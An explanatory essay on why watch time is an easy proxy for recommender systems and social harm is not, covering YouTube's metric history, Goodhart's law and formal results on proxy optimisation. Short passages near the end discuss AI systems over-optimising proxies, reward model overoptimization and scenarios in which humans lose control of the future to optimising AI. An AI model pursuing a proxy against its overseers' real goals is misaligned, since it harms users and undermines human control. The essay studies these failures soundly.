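# Why Watch Time Is Easy to Measure and Social Harm Is Not

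## What is a proxy metric, and why is watch time such a convenient one?

Online platforms such as YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram hold far more material than anyone could look through, so they rely on recommender systems, which are software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Suppose YouTube recommends a twelve-minute video and somebody watches nine minutes of it. The company then has a record of 540 seconds, attached to an account, a video, a device and a time of day. But nobody, including the viewer, has a record of whether watching the video made the viewer's year better or worse, because that would require knowing how the year would have gone otherwise.

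Critics blame ranking by predicted attention for anxiety, depression, compulsive use and political division. It is difficult to test whether they are right, partly because these harms are harder to measure than attention. Platforms record attention as a number every day for nearly every user, while the harms have no agreed unit, appear late and usually have several possible causes.

Watch time is how long a user spends watching content. It is one form of engagement, the general word for recorded user behaviour, which also includes clicks, comments and shares. Companies want engagement partly because it brings in money and partly because of what it seems to indicate. A company that treats a long watch time as a sign that a video is worthwhile is using a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that nobody can measure directly. The thing a measure is supposed to capture,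 such as anxiety or value to the user, is called its construct.

A proxy metric always differs somewhat from its construct. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, the write-up of a 2020 workshop on recommender systems, gives the example of early news recommenders, whose designers treated a click on a headline as evidence that the story was valuable to the reader. Clickbait attracts clicks even when the story isn't valuable to the reader.

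The gap tends to widen once people act on the metric. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that an observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by those who hope to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in 1997, gave the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both are usually called Goodhart's law, but Goodhart's wording is more exact because it places the failure in the relationship between two quantities. A company that makes watch time a target can still count the seconds accurately, but the inference from seconds to satisfaction weakens. Theorists have since proved results about how badly that inference can fail.

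### Harm as a comparison between two years

Harm, in the sense that most of the research needs, is how much worse off people are than they would have been without the platform or the design feature in question. A teenager who feels anxious and spends three hours a day on Instagram may or may not be a case of it. That depends on how anxious the same teenager would have been, in the same year, without Instagram. Harm per year adds up these differences over everyone affected:

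$$\text{harm per year} = \sum_i \left( W_i^{\text{without}} - W_i^{\text{with}} \right)$$

Here $W_i^{\text{with}}$ is the welfare of person $i$ over one year with the platform, and $W_i^{\text{without}}$ is their welfare over the same year without it. A term is positive if the platform left that person worse off and negative if it left them better off. The total can therefore be near zero even if the platform seriously harms some people and greatly benefits others.

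Measuring YouTube's harm to a person requires comparing her year with YouTube to the same year without it. Only one of those years happened, and no questionnaire, brain scan or server log can record the other. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, so harm differs from quantities that are merely expensive to record.

The formula also doesn't specify a unit for welfare or a scenario for "without". Lost sleep, anxiety and hostility towards political opponents do not obviously share a unit. As for the scenario, a student who deletes an app that all her friends still use may miss invitations that would be sent some other way if the whole school deleted it. Researchers call the effect of one person's treatment on people outside the treated group a spillover, and a platform meant to connect people should be expected to produce many.

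The standard way around the missing term is to compare groups. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product. Since chance alone decides who gets which version, the average in one group is a fair estimate of what would have happened in the other. The method measures only the average difference, so it can't show the effect on any one person. To compare effects measured on different scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. If scores on an anxiety questionnaire have an SD of 5 points, a feature that raises the average score by half a point has an effect of 0.1 SD. Effects of that size can matter a great deal across a billion users, but detecting them takes very large samples.

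When a randomised experiment isn't possible, a weaker option is to compare users with non-users. Partnership on AI describes this as the method in IEEE 7010, the engineering association IEEE's standard on well-being metrics for AI systems. The method is to measure users' well-being before and after a product change, then compare the difference with that in a control group of non-users. This works if well-being in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the product change. That is a strong assumption, because people who use a platform probably differ in other ways from people who have decided to stay off it.

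### How ranking runs on recorded behaviour

Ranking a feed requires predicting what the user will do in the next few minutes, not comparing a year with the platform to a year without it. The user's behavior soon shows whether the prediction was right. Many designers first tried asking people what they liked. GroupLens, a mid-1990s recommender for the discussion forum Usenet, invited readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix's early systems used star ratings. As Partnership on AI recounts, getting users to rate each thing they read or watched proved difficult, so designers turned to what people did anyway, such as clicking and buying.

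A modern system goes through roughly the following cycle each time somebody opens the app.

1. It gathers candidates: a fast, rough model picks perhaps a few hundred items out of millions.
2. For each candidate, a slower and more careful model predicts the probability of each response that the company tracks, such as a click, a like, a comment or a share.
3. It computes a score for each candidate from those probabilities.
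4. It sorts the candidates by score and displays the top of the list.
5. It logs what the user does, down to pauses and scrolling speed on some platforms.
6. Engineers, or automated jobs that they have set up, retrain the models on the new log.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \times P(a)$$

where $P(a)$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $a$ on this item, and $w_a$ is the weight that the company gives to that action. Some invented numbers show how much depends on the weights. Let a like count 1, a comment 10 and a share 20. A cookery video has predicted probabilities of 0.04, 0.005 and 0.015 for the three actions, and a video of two people shouting at each other has 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. The cookery video scores 0.39 and the shouting match 0.52, so the shouting match goes first. Cut the weight of a comment from 10 to 1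 and the scores become 0.345 and 0.25, which reverses the order. The users and the predictions are the same in both cases. Only a company's opinion about what a comment is worth has changed.

This sum can include an outcome only if the log records it often enough for a model to learn from. A month of bad sleep is left out because the log doesn't record it.

In a February 2026 primer for judges, Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues describe the cycle as an adaptive prediction loop and stress the last two steps. Small and even accidental reactions shift the predictions, the feed then offers more of the same, and the user has more chances to react to it. An endowment of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, paid for the primer, which is a reason to treat its claims about harm with some care. Its account of the mechanics is consistent with the workshop's.

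### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Watch time became prominent as a fix for an earlier proxy, clicks. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice-president of engineering, recalled that in 2008 the recommender ranked videos by popularity on one "Trending" page, which not many people watched. YouTube then personalised its recommendations, using clicks as the main signal, but by 2011 staff had noticed that clicks could mislead. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer looking for highlights of that year's Wimbledon tennis who clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks on another and finds another fan. A system that measures success by clicks would count both videos as successes, although neither was what the viewer wanted.

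In March 2012 YouTube changed its Suggested Videos feature to favour watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow's later post. YouTube told creators that year that the old design had rewarded videos for attracting clicks whether or not viewers stayed. The new one would favour videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Later in 2012 YouTube applied the same principle to search results and summed up its experiments as "less clicking, more watching".

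The company gave creators three reasons for the switch. More watching was a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found, it meant more engaged audiences for creators, and it created more opportunities for revenue. The second and third reasons are almost true by definition. The first treats watch time as a proxy for happiness, and the evidence offered for it was that total watch time and average view duration had gone up. Those figures show that a system built to increase watching did increase it, but they provide little evidence that viewers were happier. Still, a viewer who stays for twenty minutes has given better evidence of interest than one who clicks and leaves.

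Creators began to adapt almost immediately. YouTube reported in the same announcement that some had shortened their videos to raise the share that viewers finished, while others had lengthened theirs because they thought longer videos would collect more minutes. The company told them that neither tactic would reliably work. This is a small, early example of the behaviour one would expect from Goodhart's law.

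In the autumn of 2012, according to Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, YouTube's chief executive at the time, Salar Kamangar, and his lieutenants set a target of raising watch time tenfold, to a billion hours a day by the end of 2016. That would have equalled about a fifth of all the time people spent watching television. Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, dates the goal to 2013. The company met it on schedule. Goodrow (2017), in *You know what's cool?*, announced that people had reached a billion hours a day during 2016 and explained that YouTube chose watch time because it was a better guide than views to whether a viewer "really enjoyed" a video. Silicon Republic's *YouTube confirms users watch 1bn hours of video a day* (2017) called the billion hours a tenfold rise since 2012, but YouTube's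 own 2012 figure of a little over four billion hours a month, or some 130 million a day, implies a rise of seven or eight times.

Fortune (2019) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the company's plans, that YouTube had two new metrics, total time on site and "quality watch time", and that they influenced much more than recommendations.

This history doesn't describe how YouTube works today. In a 2021 post, Goodrow acknowledged that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of staying up late watching random videos. He described a newer measure, valued watchtime, which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars in a survey. He also wrote that clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes all feed a system that learns from more than 80 billion signals a day. Google's current help page, *YouTube's Recommendation System*, lists two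 goals for the algorithm, which are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a construct, so someone still has to choose proxies for it.

### Predicting seconds with a yes-or-no model

Some of the engineering from the watch-time period is public. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system with one neural network to generate candidates and another to rank them. The ranking stage uses a neat trick to predict watch time, which shows how directly the seconds watched went into the model.

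The last step of the ranking network is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, in this case whether a user clicks on a video the site has shown. Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, or the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click. YouTube's engineers weighted each video the user clicked on and watched in proportion to its watch time, and gave each video the user passed over a weight of one.

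Take $N$ occasions on which the site showed a video, of which $k$ led to a click, and write $T_i$ for the watch time that followed click $i$. With the new weights, the odds that the model learns are the total weight of the clicks divided by the total weight of the non-clicks:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N} \times \frac{1}{1-k/N}$$

The first factor on the right is the expected watch time the engineers wanted, which is the average per showing with ignored videos counted as zero. The second factor distorts this value by an amount that depends on the click rate $k/N$, and it is close to 1 when clicks are rare. If a site shows videos 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks, each followed by 300 seconds of watching, the expected watch time is 6 seconds per showing. The weighted odds are 6,000 divided by 980, or about 6.12, which is 2% too high.

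The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* works through the derivation and tests it on simulated data. When about one showing in a thousand was clicked, the model's estimate matched the true average to three decimal places. When half of all showings were clicked, the estimate was 12.6 and the true average 6.3, a doubling that the second factor predicts exactly. The approximation therefore depends on people ignoring most of what a site shows them. Engineers often discard many of the ignored items to reduce the computation needed for training. This would make the estimate inaccurate, but the post shows that correcting the weights brings it back to within about 1% of the true average.

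When the system ranks videos for a live user, it exponentiates the output of the regression (the logarithm of the odds) and uses the result as the expected watch time. Suppose one video has a 5% chance of a click and would likely be watched for 60 seconds if clicked, while another has a 2% chance and would likely be watched for 600 seconds. Ranking by clicks puts the first video on top, but ranking by expected watch time puts the second on top, with about 12 seconds to the first's 3. This was plainly an improvement for the tennis fan of 2011.

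### Watch time and harm side by side

Set against harm, watch time has nearly every property that a practical measure should have.

| | Watch time | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Seconds | None agreed; each questionnaire or diagnosis has its own scale |
| Coverage of users | Nearly all, in every session | People who answer surveys or join studies |
| Cost per observation | Close to zero once the logging exists | A survey answer, an interview or a paid participant |
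| Delay | None to speak of | Weeks to years |
| Traceability to one item | Each second belongs to one video | Builds up over many items, mixed with school, work, family and news |
| Additivity | Seconds add up across videos and people | Different harms need a common unit first |
| Link to revenue | Direct: more time, more advertisements | Slow and indirect: lawsuits, regulation, reputation, users who leave |

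Surveys could in principle ask about almost anything, including harm, but people do not open an app to fill in surveys. Partnership on AI lists the consequences: users tire of the questions, some kinds of people answer more than others, and models trained on the answers are much less accurate than models of clicks. Few people use the settings menu either. Workshop participants who ran recommender systems said that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjusted a control. YouTube has responded to sparse survey data by training a model to predict the star rating a viewer would have given, and checking it against real answers held back from training. The model fills the gaps with estimates, but only of what the survey asks, which is how good a particular video was.

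Delay probably matters most in the day-to-day running of a product. A team that tests a new autoplay setting can measure its effect on watch time within days, with a precision few social scientists get. According to Goodrow's post, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when the company demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. The figure is the company's own and comes without the underlying data. In this case, a sensible change also raised the proxy. The company could detect a change as small as 0.5% in watch time, but almost any survey would be too noisy to detect a change that small in users' anxiety.

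The billion-hour goal was possible because watch time can be added up. Seconds from a lecture in Lagos and a cartoon in Leeds go into the same total, and Goodrow remarked that a billion hours comes to more than 100,000 years of viewing. The arithmetic is sound, but it gives an hour that somebody later regrets the same weight as an hour that taught somebody to weld.

Costello and colleagues describe how time spent on a platform funded by advertising becomes revenue. When a user scrolls, software runs an instant auction for the next advertising slot and picks the winner by the size of the bid and the predicted chance that this user will respond. More time on the platform means more slots to sell and more behavioural data with which to predict responses. But advertising alone does not explain the popularity of engagement metrics. Partnership on AI found engagement dominant across business models,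 including subscriptions and philanthropy, and at public-interest organisations such as the BBC. Every operator has to care about engagement, because nobody uses a recommender system that produces none.

A trial in Los Angeles in early 2026 dealt with both kinds of quantity. The plaintiff, a young woman who had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since she was nine, held Google and Meta responsible for damage to her mental health. According to Fortune (2026), YouTube's lawyer told the jurors that she had averaged 29 minutes a day on the service over five years, or roughly 880 hours. Nobody could offer a similar figure for the effect of those hours on her. Meta's lawyer pointed out that scientists disagree even on whether social media addiction exists. Goodrow also testified. When he was asked about the billion-hour goal, The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value,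 not addiction* quotes him as saying, "YouTube is not designed to maximise time." He said it was designed to give people the most value. The plaintiff's lawyer had company documents showing that engagement was a priority, but he and Goodrow could only argue about value. The verdict went against both companies, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal that July.

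### Where watch time itself goes wrong

Watch time is an imperfect measure even of watching. Google's glossary for creators defines it as the amount of time viewers have watched a video, but a server can log only playback. A phone that keeps playing after its owner falls asleep adds hours to the total, as does a music video in a background tab. Four people watching one television are undercounted because they produce a single stream. Autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes, makes the overcounting worse. Costello and colleagues list it, along with infinite scroll, among the features that remove natural stopping points. A company can therefore raise its watch time by turning autoplay on by default, even if viewers like the videos no more than before.

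Watch time also favours long videos. Somebody who gives up on an hour-long lecture after ten minutes adds more watch time than somebody who watches all of a three-minute guide and fixes the tap. Goodrow told the jury that the company wants people to find what they want to watch "as quickly as possible". A user who gets an answer quickly and leaves is a success by that standard, but counting minutes makes the same user look like a small loss.

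These errors are small compared with those outside researchers face. The companies own the logs, so academics studying whether heavy use goes with anxiety have mostly had to ask people how much time they spend online. A 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues covered studies that compared self-reports with logs for the same people. Across 106 estimates, the two correlated at only about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement, and self-reports were seldom accurate. Questionnaires on "problematic" use, which studies of addiction tend to rely on, matched the logs even less well.

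An error of that size can make a link look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose the true correlation between time on a platform and anxiety is 0.20, and people misjudge their time in ways unrelated to their mood. A study based on self-reports should then find a correlation of about 0.08 (0.38 × 0.20), which a reader might well dismiss as negligible. If anxious people overestimate their use more than calm people do, a study can instead find a link between use and anxiety that would not appear in the logs.

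## Why does optimising a proxy pull it away from the goal?

Suppose a company can change one thing about its feed, the share of posts that are provocative. Write this share as $x$, running from 0 (none of them) to 1 (all of them). With invented numbers, a typical user watches for $W$ minutes a day, suffers harm $H$ and gets a net value $V$ from the feed:

$$W = 60 + 40x, \qquad H = 50x^2, \qquad V = W - H$$

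| Share of provocative posts | Watch time | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 68 | 2 | 66 |
| 0.4 | 76 | 8 | 68 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 18 | 66 |
| 0.8 | 92 | 32 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Watch time rises throughout the table. Net value peaks at 68, falls back to its starting level at $x = 0.8$ and ends at 50. A company that maximises watch time will choose $x = 1$, the setting with the lowest net value.

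Each 0.01 increase in $x$ adds 0.4 minutes of watching. It also adds harm roughly equal to $x$, which is close to zero at the start, 0.4 at the peak and 1 at the far end. The watch-time log shows no change when the added harm overtakes the added watching.

Early data would make watch time look like an excellent proxy. If the company had tried only the settings 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and could somehow measure net value at each, it would find a correlation of 0.995 between watch time and value, with each extra minute adding about 0.75 units of value. Extending that line to $x = 1$ gives a predicted value of about 90, but the true value is 50. The prediction is wrong even though the data are accurate, because the harm term is too small at low $x$ to bend the line.

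The example subtracts harm from watch time, which assumes that they share a unit, and the result depends heavily on the exchange rate between them. If each provocative post did half as much harm, the company's logs would be the same, but net value would peak at 76 when $x = 0.8$ and still be 75 at $x = 1$, so maximising watch time would be very nearly the right policy.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target in a reference dataset does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. The correlation describes past outcomes, but whether maximising the proxy also maximises the target depends on what each available policy would cause.

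### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The feed shows one way a proxy can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. Its examples involve windmills, school tests and snakes, but each mechanism can also occur with watch time.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the measure equals the goal plus noise, so picking the items with the highest measure also tends to pick items with unusually large noise. For example, the videos with the longest watch times probably include a disproportionate number that kept playing after the viewer fell asleep. If value and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary by equal amounts, a video that is 20 minutes above average in watch time will on average be only 10 minutes' worth above average in value. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact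 measure. It is also the mildest of the four forms, because the video with more watch time is still probably the more valuable one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, calls it the easiest form to beat, since a statistician who knows how noisy the measure is can discount high scores accordingly.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The feed example is what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. A straight line fitted the observed range well, but selection moved the feed to where the missing squared term dominates. In the other version, the relationship itself changes past some threshold. For example, the first two hours of an evening's viewing might mostly reflect interest, and the fifth mostly trouble stopping. A company that had studied only two-hour evenings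 could estimate the relationship perfectly and still be wrong about the fifth hour. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change as the system scales up.

In causal Goodhart, the intervention breaks the correlation between the proxy and the goal. Interested viewers watch for longer and probably also get more out of what they watch, so in ordinary data long viewing goes with high value. When a company switches on autoplay, it adds minutes without adding interest, so the extra minutes aren't evidence of extra value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models that score AI systems' answers, gives answer length as a similar example. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but padding an answer doesn't add any.

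Adversarial Goodhart requires another party whose goals differ. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly legendary story of British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras. Creators who lengthened their videos in 2012 to collect more watch time were doing something similar. Unlike noise, creators respond to each correction, so discounting long videos by a fixed amount would only make them switch to another tactic.

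Several mechanisms can operate at once, and studying them requires different kinds of evidence. With more data from the existing feed, a company could better estimate noise, but it would learn little about an untested setting or about tricks that creators haven't invented yet.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

In the worked example, harm was built into the formula. Pursuing a measured quantity that is good in itself can also cause a loss, because it uses up something that other good things need. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this. In its setting, a person relies on a machine to improve the world but can describe only some of what matters. The theorem makes the following assumptions.

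- The world has $L$ attributes, and the person prefers more of each.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them up.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The machine's objective, the proxy, counts only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and rises with each of those.
- The machine pushes the proxy as high as the resources allow.

If the optimisation process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Suppose the process has settled while some omitted attribute, such as sleep, is still above its minimum. Reducing sleep slightly would free some resources, and spending them on an attribute the proxy counts would raise the proxy. The proxy could therefore still rise, which contradicts the assumption that the process had settled. The argument requires only that sleep uses resources and adds nothing to the proxy.

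Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. This limit represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers' proxy includes revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is costly to measure. It leaves out diversity, which is also costly to measure, and community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

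Suppose the two counted attributes start at 1 each and the two omitted ones at 7 each, which uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100) and gives a utility of 16. As the system moves resources from the omitted attributes to the counted ones, utility rises at first, as it did with the provocative posts. It peaks at 20, the highest total possible, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until the counted attributes are at about 7.07 each and the omitted ones are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

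Ending at the floor need not be a disaster if the floor is high. A further theorem identifies when the loss is guaranteed. Loosely, if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, full optimisation takes utility below any chosen level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of revenue adds less to utility, or uses more resources, than the one before. For a feed, the user's freedom to leave provides a floor of sorts, but that floor is lower for a teenager whose friends make all their plans on the app.

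The theorem applies to a machine that has used every available resource, and no recommender in operation is known to have done so. Until a recommender reaches that point, a company can find changes that raise the measured and unmeasured attributes together, such as fixing a search box that returns the wrong videos. The theorem does not establish how close the large platforms are to running out of such changes, which is an empirical question.

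One of several remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to forbid the machine from changing any attribute the proxy omits. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in utility. But a company would have to monitor well-being to hold it constant, and it left well-being out of the proxy because well-being is hard to measure.

Another remedy is to revise the proxy regularly, each time choosing the attributes where an extra unit of resources adds the most utility. In the example, these are at first revenue and engagement quality, which are scarce. Once all four attributes reach 5, the designers should stop the machine or switch to a new proxy. This method is guaranteed to improve utility only if the machine makes no wasteful trades (such as destroying a lot of diversity for a little revenue) and changes the attributes slowly relative to how often the proxy is revised. If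 wasteful trades are possible, the policy with the best worst case is to switch the machine off immediately. The two remedies can be combined by holding omitted attributes fixed while repeatedly trading between the attribute that currently matters most and the one that matters least, which leads to the best possible state.

YouTube moved from clicks to watch time and then to survey-weighted watch time, which looks like the second remedy in practice. But in the model, the person sees the whole state of the world before each revision, including the attributes the proxy omits, while YouTube sees engagement and a sample of survey answers about individual videos.

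### Paying for the measured half of a job

Economists had studied a version of this problem thirty years earlier, with employees instead of machines. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill whatever the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes the test answers.

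In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure, such as teaching basic skills, and one that the employer cannot, such as teaching pupils to think. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus rate $\alpha$ for each unit of measured output. As long as the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate for the two parties together is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

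$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is how fast one task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of the other. $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random error in the measure.

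The numerator is the value of one more unit of measured effort, $B_1$, minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces, which is $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units worth $B_2$ each. Suppose the measure has no error, $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are both 1, and a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer. If the tasks don't interfere ($C_{12} = 0$), the best bonus rate is 1, which pays the worker the full value of the measured work. If $C_{12} = 0.5$, the best rate falls to 0.5. With $C_{12}$ still at 0.5, the best rate is zero if unmeasured effort is worth twice as much as measured effort, and negative if it is worth more than that.

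The denominator contains the error in the measure. Random error makes a worker's pay unpredictable, so a noisier measure calls for a weaker bonus. Watch time has little random error compared with typical workplace measures, which brings the denominator close to 1 but leaves the numerator unchanged. In this model, then, being able to count every second isn't enough reason to reward watch time heavily. The right size of the reward depends on the value of the unmeasured work and how much of it the reward displaces.

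Effort on one task can also make the other easier. In that case $C_{12}$ is negative, and the formula gives a larger bonus than the measured task alone would justify. A creator who learns to explain things clearly may hold viewers longer and teach them more. Anyone who objects to paying creators by watch time has to argue that the tasks compete, which may not be true for some kinds of video.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A homeowner hires a contractor and can easily measure punctuality but not care, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. The contractor is willing to work some hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are split between punctuality and care. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all the effort into punctuality. With a fixed wage, the contractor is content to divide the time as the homeowner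 asks. This result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. It explains why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although such clauses are common in commercial building, where quality standards are easier to specify.

The paper cites suggestive evidence. Electronics firms tended to use salaried salespeople rather than independent agents on commission when individual sales were hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit bonus, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. Both patterns fit the model, though firms and franchisees also differ in other ways.

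Weak incentives can work for people because people do some unmeasured work anyway. Teachers, for example, care about their pupils, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's result relies on a motivation of that kind. A ranking model gives no weight to anything outside its objective, so removing watch time would leave it with less to rank by without making it account for the user's welfare. The case for a weak or zero incentive therefore applies much better to creators and employees than to the software.

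### What machine learning adds

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that machine learning will widen an existing gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice's victory would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Helping him requires understanding why particular advice would turn out well.

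Trial and error needs a score that arrives soon after each trial. Machine learning makes trials easy to run and searches a vast number of strategies, so it speeds up progress far more on goals with such a score than on other goals. Christiano contrasts raising somebody's reported life satisfaction with helping that person live a good life, and reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. Even a company that cared equally about watch time and well-being would improve faster at watch time, because it could run thousands of informative trials on watch time for each one on well-being.

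Christiano forecast the effects of future AI systems across the whole economy, but offered no data. He accepted that people would notice and repair failing proxies for a while, but expected trouble once the system became too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it. Carl Shulman, in a comment on Christiano's post, doubted that such an in-between state would last. He thought people with reasonably well-behaved AI would quickly use it to build better-behaved AI and to undo most of the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to undo such things, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future. Shulman assumed, without offering evidence, that maximising clicks leads to manipulation.

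Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and more consistent from person to person. A model scored on predicting behaviour will therefore learn most about reactions such as anger, fear and envy, and will show people more of what triggers them. If Lerman is right, the error in using engagement to measure value is systematic rather than random. The paper is a conceptual argument that draws on other people's studies, and it does not measure the size of this bias.

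### When a proxy stays useful

Many proxies remain useful even after years of optimisation. Exam results are still a fair guide to who can do algebra, although schools teach to the exam, and a shop that maximises profit usually has to stock things people want. A theory of Goodhart's law should therefore distinguish mild cases from severe ones.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses what happens when options are selected by a proxy measure. The measure equals the goal plus an error that is independent of the goal. Somebody keeps only the options that score highest on the measure and gradually tightens the cut-off, for example from the top tenth to the top hundredth. How well the selected options serve the goal depends on how often very large errors occur compared with very large values of the goal.

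| Goal | Error | Effect on the goal of selecting ever more tightly |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Limited range | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Limited range | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of an unselected group |
| Power law with the thicker tail | Power law | Keeps rising, and the measure becomes a nearly perfect guide |

Huge errors are rare under a power law, but much less rare than under a bell curve. When the goal has a limited range and the errors follow a power law, an option with an extremely high score almost certainly got it because of a huge error, so a top ranking carries hardly any information about the goal. If the goal has a thicker tail than the errors, an extremely high score usually indicates an extremely good option. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses these results in an argument about general-purpose AI.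 It distinguishes benign Goodhart, where optimisation remains useful, from a weak form, where it becomes useless, and a strong form, where it does damage.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with thick-tailed errors, a measure that correlates at 0.9 with the goal can safely pick out only about the top half of the options. Picking the top 14% requires a correlation of 0.99, and picking the top 1% requires 0.99995. With bell-curve errors, their approximate formula implies that a correlation of about 0.95 is enough for the top 1%. A feed that selects a dozen posts from millions is far more selective, so the distribution of the errors could matter more than the correlation a company would normally report.

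It is not known whether the errors in watch time have thick tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback produces them, because a recommender changes what users like and then collects data from the changed users. Lerman describes an experiment that fits this suspicion. In MusicLab, participants chose among songs by unknown artists, listed in order of earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but they differed between runs of the same set-up, and quality, as measured in a control condition, predicted popularity poorly. Small early accidents grew into large errors in the download counts. Watch time per viewer is a different quantity from downloads, so the result is at most a hint.

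El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender that repeatedly offers content, asks the user whether to go higher or lower on a single scale, and adjusts. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the program has already shown, but the measure used to choose among versions of the program underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version with the best measured score, about 61,100, had a true score of 986, more than 98% below the 56,539 achieved by the version that was truly best. El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the drift and how much the measure underestimates it, and they say the example isn't compelling evidence about practice.

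It is optimistic to assume that the error is independent of the goal. In the table's worst row, tight selection loses its earlier gains and falls back to the average of an unselected group, but no lower. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if errors are largest where the goal is worst, selection can push the expected goal down without limit. Lerman's argument suggests that engagement is closer to this case, because it implies that the posts whose engagement most overstates their value include those that make people angry or envious.

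A poor proxy can still be useful if it is optimised less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A companion result, "Goldilocks' Law", states that for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the present state of affairs, provided the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. Similarly, with the provocative feed, following watch time from $x = 0$ to $x = 0.4$ and then stopping would have worked well, but the watch-time figures don't show that 0.4 is the place to stop.

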